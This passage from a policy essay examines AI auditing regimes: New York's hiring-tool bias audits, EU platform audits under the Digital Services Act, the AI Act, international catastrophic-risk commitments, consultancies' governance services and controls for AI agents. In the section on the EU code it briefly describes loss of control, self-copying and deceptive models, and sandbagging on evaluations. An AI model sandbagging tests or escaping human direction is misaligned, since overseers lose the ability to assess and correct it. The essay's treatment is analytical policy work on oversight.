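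That is a worst case, and Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the share fell to 28%. Even so, a reader who sees a ratio of 0.9 in one of these reports often can't conclude that the tool passed.

One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the results contained no information about the tool. In 54% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate, as the rules require. Several employers that used the video interview company HireVue appeared to have posted partly identical results, probably because they had pooled their data. Job seekers therefore could not tell how much of an audit described the employer who posted it.

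Gerchick and colleagues also found tables in which the selection rate did not equal the number selected divided by the number who applied. The mistake is embarrassing, but the survival test worked as intended, since strangers caught the error from the published figures. They could not check the applicants behind the table. In Gujarat, this kind of check exposed the false reports.

### What the auditors said about their work

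Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other practitioners between July 2023 and January 2024. Most liked what the law was trying to do but thought it worked badly. One compared the law to the first pancake, which is always pretty awful but has to come before the better ones.

Auditors could do the calculations easily but struggled to get the data. The law binds the employer, but the software vendor usually holds the records and had no duty to share them. Some vendors cited confidentiality agreements. Some clients had never collected data on sex or race, and a few believed that this made bias impossible. The city prohibits auditors from guessing these characteristics, but interviewees said it happened anyway, often from candidates' names. In one case, a client with no data on gender assumed an even split because the national population is about half female.

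The rules also gave little guidance on which records to sample. One auditor said that anyone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". That auditor and others said they would never do this, but someone reading an audit report cannot tell an honest sample from one chosen to produce good results.

The interviewees disagreed about what independence meant. The law bars auditors from having a financial stake in the employer or the tool, but some auditors also sold advice on data governance or reducing bias, often to clients they already knew. Two of them noted that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act would stop a financial auditor from combining certain services. Others argued that working more closely with clients improved the audit because it improved the clients' data. Another department of the employer carried out at least some early audits, on the theory that it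 was independent enough. Several of the firms refused to call themselves auditors and instead offered to make clients "audit ready". Two interviewees said such advice paid better than auditing.

The large consultancies were not conducting these audits at the time. Holistic AI and DCI Consulting Group each produced about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, and BABL AI produced about a sixth. All three are specialists. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes software that another specialist, Eticas.ai, built to automate the required tests. The paper also lists the law's gaps, including the groups it omits and the unreliability of the data. A specialist can legitimately sell compliance with a legal minimum while criticizing that minimum.

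### How the city enforced the law

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144 mostly by waiting for complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the law's first two years and called the enforcement ineffective.

The Comptroller's staff tested the complaints system by calling the city's general helpline. According to DLA Piper, operators misrouted 75% of the calls, so those calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that an operator told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. The low number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

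The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving issues such as the auditor's independence, the data and the method. The companies came from lists of employers that had published audits, so the Comptroller's review showed that the department missed faults in the documents it reviewed, but could show very little about employers that published nothing.

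Wright and colleagues had understood the law to give the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller concluded that it could do so and rarely did. In its reply, the department said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it lacked resources. It fully accepted ten of the 13 recommendations, among them better training, monitoring of the yearly deadline and demonstrations of the tools, and partly accepted another. But it declined to look for violations beyond complaints, to study why there were so few complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations that the Comptroller had found. (Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, whose own audits are among those a stricter department would inspect. Stricter enforcement would also bring DCI more clients.)

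The city may have become tougher since. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to expect more aggressive enforcement across the department's work under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, who had more money and staff. The City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how automated tools affect employees.

### Europe's yearly platform audits

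The Digital Services Act requires much broader audits than New York's law does. Its audit requirement covers services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, TikTok and Google Search. Their providers must assess and reduce the *systemic risks* their services create, including the spread of illegal content and effects on fundamental rights, elections and public health. Under Article 37, an outside auditor checks each year whether the company has met these and all its other duties under the Act.

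Detailed rules from 2023 govern how the auditor does this. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024) examines them line by line. The platform proposes the benchmarks for its own audit. For example, the Act requires platforms to handle reports of illegal content in a timely manner, so a platform might define "timely" as within 72 hours, and the auditor would test whether it met that deadline. An auditor who thinks 72 hours is too long can say so, but would most naturally do it through a conclusion of "positive with comments", which still counts as a pass.

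The other possible conclusions are "positive" and "negative". A negative conclusion on any one duty makes the overall opinion negative, so the overall opinion is a crude guide to how well a platform did. The auditor must reach each conclusion with reasonable assurance, the higher of the two levels of assurance that accountants use. Google and Booking.com objected to this requirement while the rules were in draft. Google argued that different auditors would apply the standard inconsistently in such a new field, and Booking.com argued that other sectors generally reserve it for highly quantitative matters. Companies that face an audit have an obvious interest in a weaker one, but Booking.com's objection had merit, because it is hard to see what it would mean to be reasonably sure that a recommendation algorithm has not harmed an election.

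Under Article 37(5), an auditor who cannot examine some element or form an opinion on it may leave it out of the report if the report explains why.

The independence rules are stricter than New York's. The auditor must not have sold the platform related services, such as consultancy or content moderation, in the year before the audit, and its fee can't depend on the result. But a sentence added to the final version of the detailed rules says that the independence provisions should not exclude firms that audit the platform's financial accounts.

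### Three predictions about the auditors

Before any platform had published an audit, Terzis and colleagues predicted that the big accounting networks would take much of the work, turn open-ended social questions into a standard service, and use Article 37(5) to avoid questions that were hard to standardize.

The networks have a long record of making work for themselves through legislation. As Terzis and colleagues recount, founders of the firms that became Deloitte and PwC helped to write a British law of 1868 on railway accounts and went on to audit the railways. They read the added sentence about financial auditors as an invitation to the Big Four, and asked whether a firm such as EY would think twice before giving a negative report to a client like Meta or Google. The first round of reports, published in late 2024, showed who had won the work at some of the best-known platforms:

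| Platform | Auditor under the Act, first round | Auditor of the owner's accounts | Commission findings against it by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram | EY | EY | Preliminary: researchers' access to data; reporting of illegal content and appeals |
| Google Search and YouTube | EY | EY | None |
| LinkedIn | Deloitte | Deloitte | None |
| TikTok | KPMG | Private company | Preliminary: advertising library (later settled) and researchers' access to data |
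| X | FTI Consulting | Private company | Final: misleading blue ticks, advertising library and researchers' access to data; €120 million fine |
| Wikipedia | Holistic AI | KPMG | None |

The first prediction was largely right. EY audits both the accounts and the platform compliance of Meta and Google, so a dispute over a recommendation algorithm could put a much larger relationship at risk. X and Wikipedia were exceptions. X hired a consultancy outside the Big Four, and Wikipedia hired one of the specialists from the New York market.

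The Commission's findings are a useful check on the audits, but a finding against a platform does not prove that its auditor was wrong. Suppose a platform promises to answer researchers' requests for data within 30 days, and does. Its auditor can honestly report that the platform met that benchmark, even if the Commission objects that the application form is so burdensome that few researchers finish it. Then the main fault is in letting the platform write its own benchmark.

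Most of the duties in the last column are concrete enough for an outsider to retest, which is probably one reason the Commission reached findings on them first. Anyone can search an advertising library, and any qualified researcher can apply for data and record what comes back. In the case of X's blue ticks, the Commission objected that anyone could pay for verified status without the company meaningfully checking who they were.

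The second prediction was that auditors would standardise the hard questions. Terzis and colleagues argue that a serious study of social effects needs creative methods, while an accounting firm wants a procedure it can repeat for every client. The official rules also encourage standardisation, because every report must follow a common template that goes through the Act duty by duty. But the template sets only the form of a report, so the prediction depends on the benchmarks used. For harm to teenagers, for example, it would hold if the benchmark were that the platform held and documented a risk workshop, but not if it were a measured change in what teenagers see. Auditors have an incentive to choose the workshop, which is cheaper for them and safer for their clients. I think the prediction is plausible but not proved.

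But open-ended duties can be tested. In July 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that the shopping platform Temu had failed to properly assess the risk of illegal products on its site. Part of the evidence was a mystery shopping exercise, which found that shoppers were very likely to come across unsafe baby toys and small electronics. This is close to sending a second team to sample a factory's chimney emissions. An auditor could do the same without an agreed theory of systemic risk.

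Terzis and colleagues fear that the exit clause will give "a false level of assurance" by letting auditors drop the most important social questions. This seems only half right to me. An auditor who openly reports being unable to assess a platform's effect on elections is more honest than one who passes the platform on the strength of a workshop, and the admission shows the regulator where to look. The danger is greater when auditors omit things routinely and don't have to justify it, as under New York's rule about small groups. Wright and colleagues found that auditors had legally omitted 20% of impact ratios because the group was too small, mostly for Indigenous people.

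Britain chose a different design for its Online Safety Act of 2023. The regulator, Ofcom, can demand a "skilled person's report" on a particular problem, rather than a yearly audit of every large platform. Ofcom either nominates the person or approves the platform's choice, so a platform could not pick a lenient auditor on its own. Ofcom expects to use this power mostly in serious cases, which would mean far fewer audits than a yearly requirement.

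### Hired auditors and the want of firm criteria

Under the standards bodies' definitions, a firm such as EY is a third party when it audits Facebook. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) instead classes any auditor under contract to the company as *internal*, including the "independent auditors" of Article 37. Internal auditors typically aim to limit the company's liability and test whether it meets corporate or industry expectations. *External* auditors, such as journalists, academics and campaign groups, choose their own targets and answer to the people a system affects, but they struggle to get data and may face retaliation.

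Birhane and colleagues reviewed 341 academic audit studies, along with work by journalists, regulators, law firms, campaigners and consultancies. They found that only some audits led to consequences such as a redesign, a recall or a new rule. Their classification of auditors explains much of what happened in New York, where hired auditors had access and produced mostly reassuring tables, while unpaid students and campaigners without access discovered that few such tables existed. The classification is less useful for telling good hired auditors from bad ones, because it puts them all in one class.

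Guidehouse, a consultancy that had once been PwC's American public-sector business, worked under very different conditions, as the independent reviewer of a court-supervised settlement with Meta, Facebook's owner. The US Justice Department had alleged that Meta's advertising system steered housing adverts away from people on the basis of race and sex. In the 2022 settlement, Meta agreed to build a system that would narrow the gap between the people an advertiser was trying to reach and the people who saw the advert. The two sides then agreed that the gap should be no more than 10% for over nine in ten housing adverts when measured by sex, and for about eight in ten when measured by estimated race.

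Guidehouse was also a hired consultancy, but Meta could not choose the benchmark alone, and the Justice Department could go back to court if Meta missed a target. However, the arrangement covered only one kind of discrimination in a few kinds of advertising, and it took a lawsuit to establish.

Auditors elsewhere say they would welcome criteria like these. They argue that legislators write a vague law, leave the auditor to work out what it means, and then blame the auditor for the result. The New York interviews support this argument. The city changed its scoring measure from the average to the median while audits were being prepared, and it published little on sampling. Some auditors tried to do more than the law required. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) sets out criteria that practising auditors wrote for Local Law 144. These cover the client's governance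 and risk assessment as well as the compulsory ratios, because the auditors thought that mathematics alone would miss much of the bias.

The defence holds up better for Europe than for New York. No one has told EY how much harm to teenagers is too much, but New York gave a formula for the impact ratio, and more than half the audits still contained a figure that the formula rules out. Software vendors also lobbied for the narrow definition that let so many New York employers decide they were exempt, and Terzis and colleagues note that the accounting networks have for over a century resisted laws that would tell them *how* to audit. A small specialist in hiring software can fairly complain about unclear rules, but that history makes the complaint less persuasive from the accounting networks.

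### The AI Act mostly lets providers check themselves

The EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems in many fields, but it creates only a limited market for compulsory audits because it requires outside assessment mainly for some biometric systems and for AI inside products that already needed it, such as many medical devices. Most other providers assess themselves. The provider of a hiring tool, for example, examines its own quality management system and technical documents, signs a declaration that the tool complies, and enters the tool in an EU database. Harmonised standards, once they exist, should make this easier.

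For hiring software, the Act takes nearly the opposite approach to New York's. The city requires an outside auditor but little more than a table of ratios. The Act requires providers to manage risks, examine their data for bias, test accuracy and design for human oversight, but lets them assess their own compliance. Regulators can demand the documents, so the evidence should exist, but a rejected applicant will see only a database entry. Consultancies can still help providers prepare, and nothing in the Act stops the same firm from writing the risk assessment and then reviewing it.

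The EU's duties for high-risk AI were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus came into force that July and postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). A system already on the market when the duties for it start will generally be exempt until its provider significantly changes its design.

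## Catastrophic risk in the principles and in the service offerings, 2023–2026

The AI Act's rules on hiring software and credit decisions deal mostly with harm to one applicant or customer at a time. In 2023 governments also began to write about *catastrophic risk*, the risk that AI causes mass harm. AI might help someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid, or people might lose control of it. The OECD's 2019 principles had covered safety only in general terms. Four international texts published between October 2023 and July 2025 named these dangers and set out increasingly specific steps for AI developers to address them.

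### Four texts in under two years

The G7 published the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* on 30 October 2023. The voluntary code lists risks that developers should test for, especially before release. The list begins with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also includes hacking, interference with critical infrastructure, models "making copies of themselves", harmful bias and breaches of privacy. Under the code, developers should attend to each risk "as appropriate", so they decide how much testing each one needs.

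Two days later, at a summit Britain hosted at Bletchley Park, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" in the most capable models, through misuse or problems of control. They assigned a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety to the developers of *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The declaration encouraged developers to explain how they would measure and limit dangerous capabilities, but it created no legal duties.

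At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made more definite promises. The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), announced by the UK and South Korean governments, commit each company to setting thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced. If a company cannot keep a model below its thresholds, it has promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Outsiders should be able to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, but the company chooses the thresholds, with advice from governments and others. It may also withhold details from the public if disclosing them would be dangerous or commercially harmful. According to the UK government, 27 nations agreed at the same summit to develop shared thresholds, including for AI help with biological and chemical weapons.

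The most detailed text is the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI models. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, specified four risks that a developer must always assess:

- helping people to carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, or causing accidents with such materials
- loss of control, meaning that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
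- enabling large, sophisticated cyberattacks
- manipulating large populations or powerful decision-makers

Developers that sign the code can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. For each risk, they write scenarios of how the harm could occur, test the model, estimate the risk and compare the estimate with criteria they set beforehand. If the risk is too high, they add safeguards and assess the model again. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that they must repeat this until every risk is acceptable.

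The code also requires testers to try at least as hard as the attackers in the scenario would, and to guard against *sandbagging*, in which a model performs worse on a test than it could. Testers must have enough time, and 20 working days is a reasonable minimum for most evaluations. Where appropriate, they also get a version of the model with few or no safeguards. The developer must also bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or the developer has failed to find anyone suitable.

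The developer sends its unredacted safety framework to the EU's AI Office, which can check whether the company followed it. Customers and the public see much less. If a developer keeps to the code, catastrophic risk passes the survival test in that developer's own documents, because the regulator is an outsider who can check.

### What three firms offer

This comparison covers only IBM, EY and Accenture, and the evidence on EY is thin. A reasonable sample of the market for responsible AI services would also include Deloitte, KPMG, PwC, Capgemini, Infosys, TCS, Cognizant, McKinsey and BCG, and the comparison supports no findings about those nine firms. Public descriptions also reveal little about what any firm does privately for a client.

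IBM's *AI governance consulting*, an undated service description, warns potential clients about regulatory fines, model failures and lost trust. IBM offers to set up ethics boards, write a risk management framework and install software guardrails for fairness, explainability and transparency. The description does not mention weapons, loss of control or models that deceive their users or testers. It offers guidance on cybersecurity threats, but not on the misuse of AI for large attacks.

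IBM is a revealing case because it also trains models. It signed the Seoul commitments, and the European Commission lists it among the signatories of the EU code. No other firm in the sample appears on either list. (The safety chapter applies only to the most powerful models, so IBM's signature may not yet have required it to run any of these tests.)

| Concern | EU code, which IBM signed as a developer | IBM's consulting service |
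|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Always assessed | Not mentioned |
| Large cyberattacks | Always assessed | General guidance on cyber threats |
| Loss of control | Always assessed | Not mentioned |
| Deceptive models | A source of loss of control; testers must guard against it | Not mentioned |
| Fairness | An example to consider when looking for further risks | Software guardrails |
| Explainability | Its absence is a possible source of risk | Software guardrails |

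EY has begun to address the most advanced AI in its material for company boards. *From Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligence* (Jackson, 2026), an article by one of EY's assurance leaders published on 1 October 2026, covers how enterprises can build trust through governance, controls, independent assurance and board oversight. *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Duggan, 2026), a briefing published a month later, is about a pledge by AI companies that includes the use of outside auditors or evaluators. EY's introductions to the two pieces are too general to show whether EY has a procedure for any catastrophic risk.

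The firm's other material mostly presents oversight as a way to use more AI. EY's *Know Your AI* service (2023) offers evidence, controls and human oversight so that clients can "move faster and scale responsibly". EY (2026) later argued that with guardrails and continuous oversight, organisations "can expand autonomy with confidence". EY and the accountancy body ACCA also published a paper on AI assessments in 2025. *EY & ACCA urge trustworthy AI with robust assessment frameworks* (Knowles, 2025) summarises the assessments as helping organisations ensure that their AI is well governed, compliant and reliable, but a bank's model could be all three and still be able to help a stranger design a pathogen.

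Some of the confusion comes from the word *control*. The EU code uses it to mean people's power over the model. In a governance service, a control is a measure such as an approval step. Firms now sell many of these controls for AI agents. A director who hears that all the controls are working could easily conclude that the model is also under control in the code's sense.

Accenture is the clearest exception to the pattern at IBM. In 2020 it had left deliberate harm out of its case for governance. In September 2026 it agreed to evaluate the models of the AI developer Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. Its staff will *red-team* the models (attack them to find failures), assess their alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their developers intend) and test their safeguards.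 Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report, so it is unclear what evidence outsiders will get.

### Why a consultancy might leave catastrophe out

The simplest explanation is that most clients use models that someone else trained. The international texts support this, since the Seoul commitments cover only frontier AI and the safety chapter applies to providers of powerful models, "not AI systems". IBM also fits this explanation, because it accepted commitments on severe risk as a developer but sells help with fairness and compliance to companies that mostly deploy AI.

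Clients may also be unwilling to pay to prevent harm that falls on other people. In an invented example, a water company worth £50 million uses AI to help run its treatment plants, and each year there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that the system contributes to a disaster costing the public £10 billion. The expected harm to the public is £100,000 a year. But the company's owners can't lose more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is only £500 a year. An assessment that costs £20,000 and halves the risk would reduce the public's expected harm by £50,000 a year but the owners' expected loss by only £250, so the owners have no financial reason to buy it.

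Discrimination also harms people other than the client, but consultancies sell many services to address it because the law turned some of that harm into a cost for the client. The costs IBM warns about, starting with fines, all fall on the client. Pressure seems to have had a similar effect on Anthropic. A Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026), linked Anthropic's partnership with Accenture to growing pressure on developers from regulators, companies and researchers.

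A lack of accepted measures is a weaker explanation, because it has not usually kept the industry out of a market. Catastrophic risk has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. The Seoul companies each set their own thresholds, and governments had only agreed to work on shared ones. The EU code describes the best methods for ensuring safety as still evolving. But consultancies sold ethics toolkits in 2018, when measures of fairness conflicted, and auditors of online platforms reach conclusions about duties that the law barely defines.

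Access to the model is a more serious obstacle. A bank that rents a model over the internet can send it questions and read the answers. Under the EU code, evaluators may also need the model's internal calculations, its raw outputs, its written reasoning and a version with few safeguards. The bank can't give its consultant any of these, but it could still pay for *black-box* tests, which need only questions and answers. Such tests could check, for example, whether the bank's chatbot helps people plan a cyberattack. Lack of access therefore explains why consultancies can't offer deployers a full evaluation, but not why a catalogue would leave out catastrophic risk.

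The relevant expertise is also largely outside the consultancies. The EU code suggests that evaluators should have a doctorate or similar research experience, have designed a respected test for the risk, or have worked for three years in a relevant field. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has written an example safety framework for a hypothetical developer, covering the EU code's four risks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic also named SecureBio, a specialist in biological risk, as an evaluator alongside Accenture. Governments have built their own testing institutes.

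*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) combines several of these explanations. It compares nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries, including aviation, nuclear cybersecurity and medical software. Public bodies were more involved where accidents could hurt outsiders, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive and checking was expensive. In aviation, public bodies helped design the audits and collect and judge the evidence. For radio devices, private auditors collected and judged the evidence, and public bodies supervised the auditors.

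Frontier AI looks much more like aviation on these criteria. Stein and colleagues therefore recommended that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests of models, especially tests that need inside access. They thought private firms under public oversight might be more efficient at black-box testing and at auditing governance and security. That would give consultancies roughly the work they already do. The study describes who audits what but did not measure whether the audits worked, and nine cases can't establish that the nature of the risk determined who did the auditing.

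In the Accenture partnership, Anthropic agreed to open its models and spend money, and Accenture took on the work despite the missing standards, using a specialist unit for the expertise. This suggests that a firm can overcome a lack of measures, access and expertise for the right client. The partnership doesn't show whether it mattered more that the client trained models or that it was willing to pay, because both were true of Anthropic. The evidence is also limited to one contract, which had only just begun.

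### The case for leaving it to developers

Omitting catastrophic risk from a service for banks and retailers may be a sensible division of labour. Hospitals rely on a manufacturer that knows the drug and a regulator that can stop its sale, rather than repeating the clinical trials themselves. Similarly, a developer that makes its model refuse to help with weapons protects every company that uses the model through the developer's service.

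Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, welcomed the declaration's emphasis on developers and noted that most are well-resourced technology companies. A small insurer that uses their models lacks the staff and money to evaluate them for biological risk.

Duplicating evaluations would also be wasteful. If 1,000 companies each repeated the same 20-day evaluation of one model, they would spend 20,000 working days learning roughly what the developer could have told them. Repeating them widely could even be dangerous, because serious tests need deep access to a model and sometimes involve hazardous knowledge. Under the EU code, developers should weigh the security risks of giving evaluators such access.

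A client that knows nobody has tested its model for weapons risk is arguably better off than one that wrongly believes its consultant has. A consultancy that felt obliged to cover catastrophic risk might add a line to its risk register, hold a workshop and score the danger as "unlikely". Michael Power's account of auditing suggests that an organisation could then value the completed form more than any reduction in risk.

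But the line between developer and deployer is less clear than the aircraft comparison suggests. Suppose a synthetic DNA company lets an AI model approve orders. The developer may have tested whether the model explains how to make a virus, but it probably never tested whether the model would approve a dangerous order disguised as several harmless ones. Only the DNA company knows how its ordering system works. A standard fairness review might check whether the model rejects customers from some countries too often and miss this danger.

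The EU code addresses part of this problem. Developers have to consider, as far as they can foresee, how other companies may build their models into software, and the code encourages them to cooperate with those companies. Models that anyone can download raise a harder problem, because a company that retrains one may weaken the developer's safeguards, sometimes unintentionally. The division of labour still seems right for most office chatbots, but it works badly for the fairly small number of deployers that handle dangerous materials, run critical infrastructure or modify powerful models themselves.

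### What boards learn from a catalogue

The opposing view is that consultancies mislead boards by leaving out catastrophic risk, even if developers are the right people to test for it. Few directors are AI specialists. When a consultant gives them a framework with headings for fairness, privacy, security and reliability, they may reasonably take it for a complete list of what can go wrong. In Power's terms, a danger with no category in the risk register never becomes a "risk" for the company. Consultancies supply many of these categories, so boards can overlook the dangers that consultancies leave out.

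A board's understanding of AI risk affects more than its own company's systems. A board that has never heard of loss of control won't ask its AI supplier about it, and large customers are among the few outsiders whose questions developers have a commercial reason to answer. Directors also decide what their companies tell governments about regulation. If they think AI risk means only biased outputs and regulatory fines, they may see stricter rules for frontier developers as an unnecessary cost.

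A consultant could inform a board about catastrophic risk without testing anything. Before signing a contract, a client could ask whether the supplier has published a safety framework, which severe risks outside evaluators have tested for, and whether the client could switch the model off and keep operating. A consultancy could add these questions to its catalogue with little work. Limited access and expertise are good reasons not to sell evaluations, but they do not justify omitting the subject.

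The weak point in this argument is the claim about how directors learn. They also read newspapers, talk to their lawyers and hear politicians discuss AI risk, so a consultant's list may have little effect on what they believe. Not every firm is silent, either. EY now writes for boards about superintelligence and about a White House accord under which leading developers have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, as *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported. But firms whose lists still resemble IBM's could add a few questions for suppliers with little effort, so the division of labour is a weak excuse for leaving them out.

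### The objection from fairness and rights scholars

Some scholars of fairness and human rights think the greater danger is that catastrophic risk gets too much attention. In March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two of their co-authors on a well-known critique of language models responded to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They argued that the letter focused on hypothetical risks and ignored harm that AI companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers and concentrating power. Before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 campaign groups, unions and individuals similarly complained that the summit had marginalized the people most affected by AI.

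The argument is partly that officials, researchers and journalists who work on one problem have less time for others. It is also that talk of enormous future dangers serves developers, because it makes their products seem very powerful and draws attention away from conduct that regulators could punish today. On this view, a rejected job applicant would lose out if consultancies refocused their services on the risk of biological weapons.

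The international texts give the critics some support. The countries at Bletchley called fairness, bias and privacy "critically important", but the agenda they set concerned frontier AI. The G7 put bias in the same list as weapons. By 2025 the EU code had four risks that developers must always assess, while discrimination was only among the examples they draw on when looking for further risks. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do cover bias, but the EU has since postponed them.

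In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, however, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) found that reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. This is good evidence about readers of news stories, but it doesn't show how ministries or companies divide their budgets.

Work on catastrophic risk shows little sign of displacing work on bias in consulting services. IBM offers software for fairness and nothing for weapons risks, the reverse of what critics fear. The money Anthropic and Accenture plan to spend on evaluating frontier models probably would not have gone to bias audits of hiring software, since employers and software vendors pay for those. Competition for resources is more plausible inside governments, where the same few officials may have to supervise both kinds of risk.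 Regulators in New York already said they lacked the resources to look for violations of the hiring law, and a new duty to inspect frontier developers would worsen such shortages unless it came with its own staff.

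## Selling AI agents and governing them, 2024–2026

An *AI agent* is an AI system that uses tools and takes actions to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. A chatbot can tell a hotel manager which supplier has the cheapest towels, while an agent can also order them. IBM's governance service did not cover loss of control as the EU code uses the term, but by 2026 consultancies were selling many controls for agents. The same firms installed agents for clients and used them in their own work.

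### Alliances with the AI developers

In May 2024 PwC became the first reseller of ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for companies. Similar deals followed, and the companies' own announcements give some idea of their size:

| Date | Companies | What they announced |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | PwC and OpenAI | ChatGPT Enterprise for about 100,000 PwC staff in the US and Britain; PwC to resell it |
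| November 2024 | KPMG's US firm and Google | KPMG to invest $100 million in its Google Cloud business and expects $1 billion in growth |
| October 2025 | Deloitte and Anthropic | Anthropic's Claude models for more than 470,000 Deloitte staff; 15,000 to be certified in using them |
| December 2025 | Accenture and Anthropic | A joint business group; training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff |
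| December 2025 | Cognizant, Infosys, TCS and Wipro with Microsoft | More than 50,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot assistant at each firm |
| February 2026 | Accenture, BCG, Capgemini and McKinsey with OpenAI | Multi-year partnerships to install Frontier, OpenAI's platform for agents |

These figures measure different things, and none is revenue from clients. The 470,000 figure counts people who have access to a model, which doesn't show how many use it. But the firms clearly expect to earn a lot from installing AI, and they have trained their staff on particular suppliers' models.

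Some consultancies also run AI agents at scale. In March 2025 EY announced 150 agents to help 80,000 of its tax staff. Deloitte's audit and assurance business published *Agentic AI systems in audit*, an article on how clients can scale autonomous agents "responsibly". Deloitte's US website lists Google, Amazon's cloud business and Salesforce among its alliances.

A firm in this position has a reason to recommend controls that let a client use more agents, and less reason to recommend using none. Accenture's position is especially awkward because it sells work built on Claude, has agreed to evaluate Anthropic's models, and isn't covered by the American limits on selling advice to audit clients.

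The firms can reasonably reply that people who install agents every week know how agents fail. A consultant who has never connected an agent to a payment system would probably write poor rules for such an agent. This is a good argument for having installers design the controls, but a weaker one for letting them judge whether the controls work.

### Surveys by the sellers

Firms that sell AI governance also produce much of the evidence that companies need it. On 15 September 2026 EY (2026) published its AI Risk and Governance Survey under the headline that autonomous AI "outpaces oversight". Jackson and McLain (2026) wrote the firm's article on the results, *AI governance has entered its next phase*. Both work in EY's assurance business, which sells the kind of review the survey recommends.

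The *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) sampled 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth more than $1 billion. Of these, 98% said their company had a formal AI governance policy, but 26% said they could not detect unauthorised AI agents in their own systems. Among the 91% piloting or deploying agents, about half had not updated their governance to cover them. Forty-seven percent admitted bypassing governance at some point to meet a deadline, and 36% had suffered an AI incident with material negative effects.

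The gap between the first two figures looks like decoupling, since a policy on agents is of little use to a company that cannot find them. However, the phrase "at some point" covers both a company that skipped one form and a company that ignores its rules every week. The 26% figure may be too low, because the survey did not test whether the other executives' companies could do what they claimed. Even if EY had drawn the sample at random, the margin of error on that figure would be about six percentage points.

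Neely, who advises companies on AI governance, thought the most useful finding was that 92% of companies that put deployments through formal assurance review found problems. He added that the reviews changed deployment decisions. That matters more than the 92% figure, because almost any reviewer can find something to report.

An earlier EY poll, released in March 2026, found that 52% of department-level AI projects at technology companies were running without formal approval or oversight (EY, 2026). The release defined "autonomous AI" as highly independent systems that can perform "any intellectual task" at or above human level. Such systems would be far more capable than an agent that orders supplies, so it is hard to know which systems the executives had in mind.

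In December, EY and the research firm Oxford Economics published a larger survey, of 1,754 business and government leaders. According to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026), 41% let agents make or approve material business decisions. Only 6%, about 105 organisations, had what EY calls an "agentic chain of control", meaning they could monitor most or all of their agents, detect problems and recover from them. The Chinese version of EY's release adds that 99% had dealt with at least one agent problem or near miss in the past year, which is a low threshold because near misses count.

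EY's (2026) headline finding was that organisations with connected controls were more likely to report greater savings. As with Accenture's similar claim in 2020, this may only be because well-run organisations have both better controls and larger savings.

Another seller, the accounting and advisory firm Grant Thornton, found a similar gap when it surveyed 950 senior business leaders in February and March 2026. Axios' *The work AI boom is outrunning oversight* (2026) reports that 75% of boards had approved major AI investments but 48% had not set expectations for governing AI. The agreement between the surveys makes a real gap more plausible, but both firms benefit from reporting one.

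### A purchasing agent and its controls

Suppose a chain of 40 hotels uses an agent to buy linen, food and cleaning supplies. (The chain and its figures are invented.) The agent reads stock levels, asks suppliers for quotes, places orders and matches invoices to deliveries. Its instructions are to keep every hotel stocked at the lowest price. A consultancy installs the agent and sells the chain a governance package with the usual parts:

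- An *inventory* lists every agent the chain runs, with its owner, purpose, underlying model and tools.
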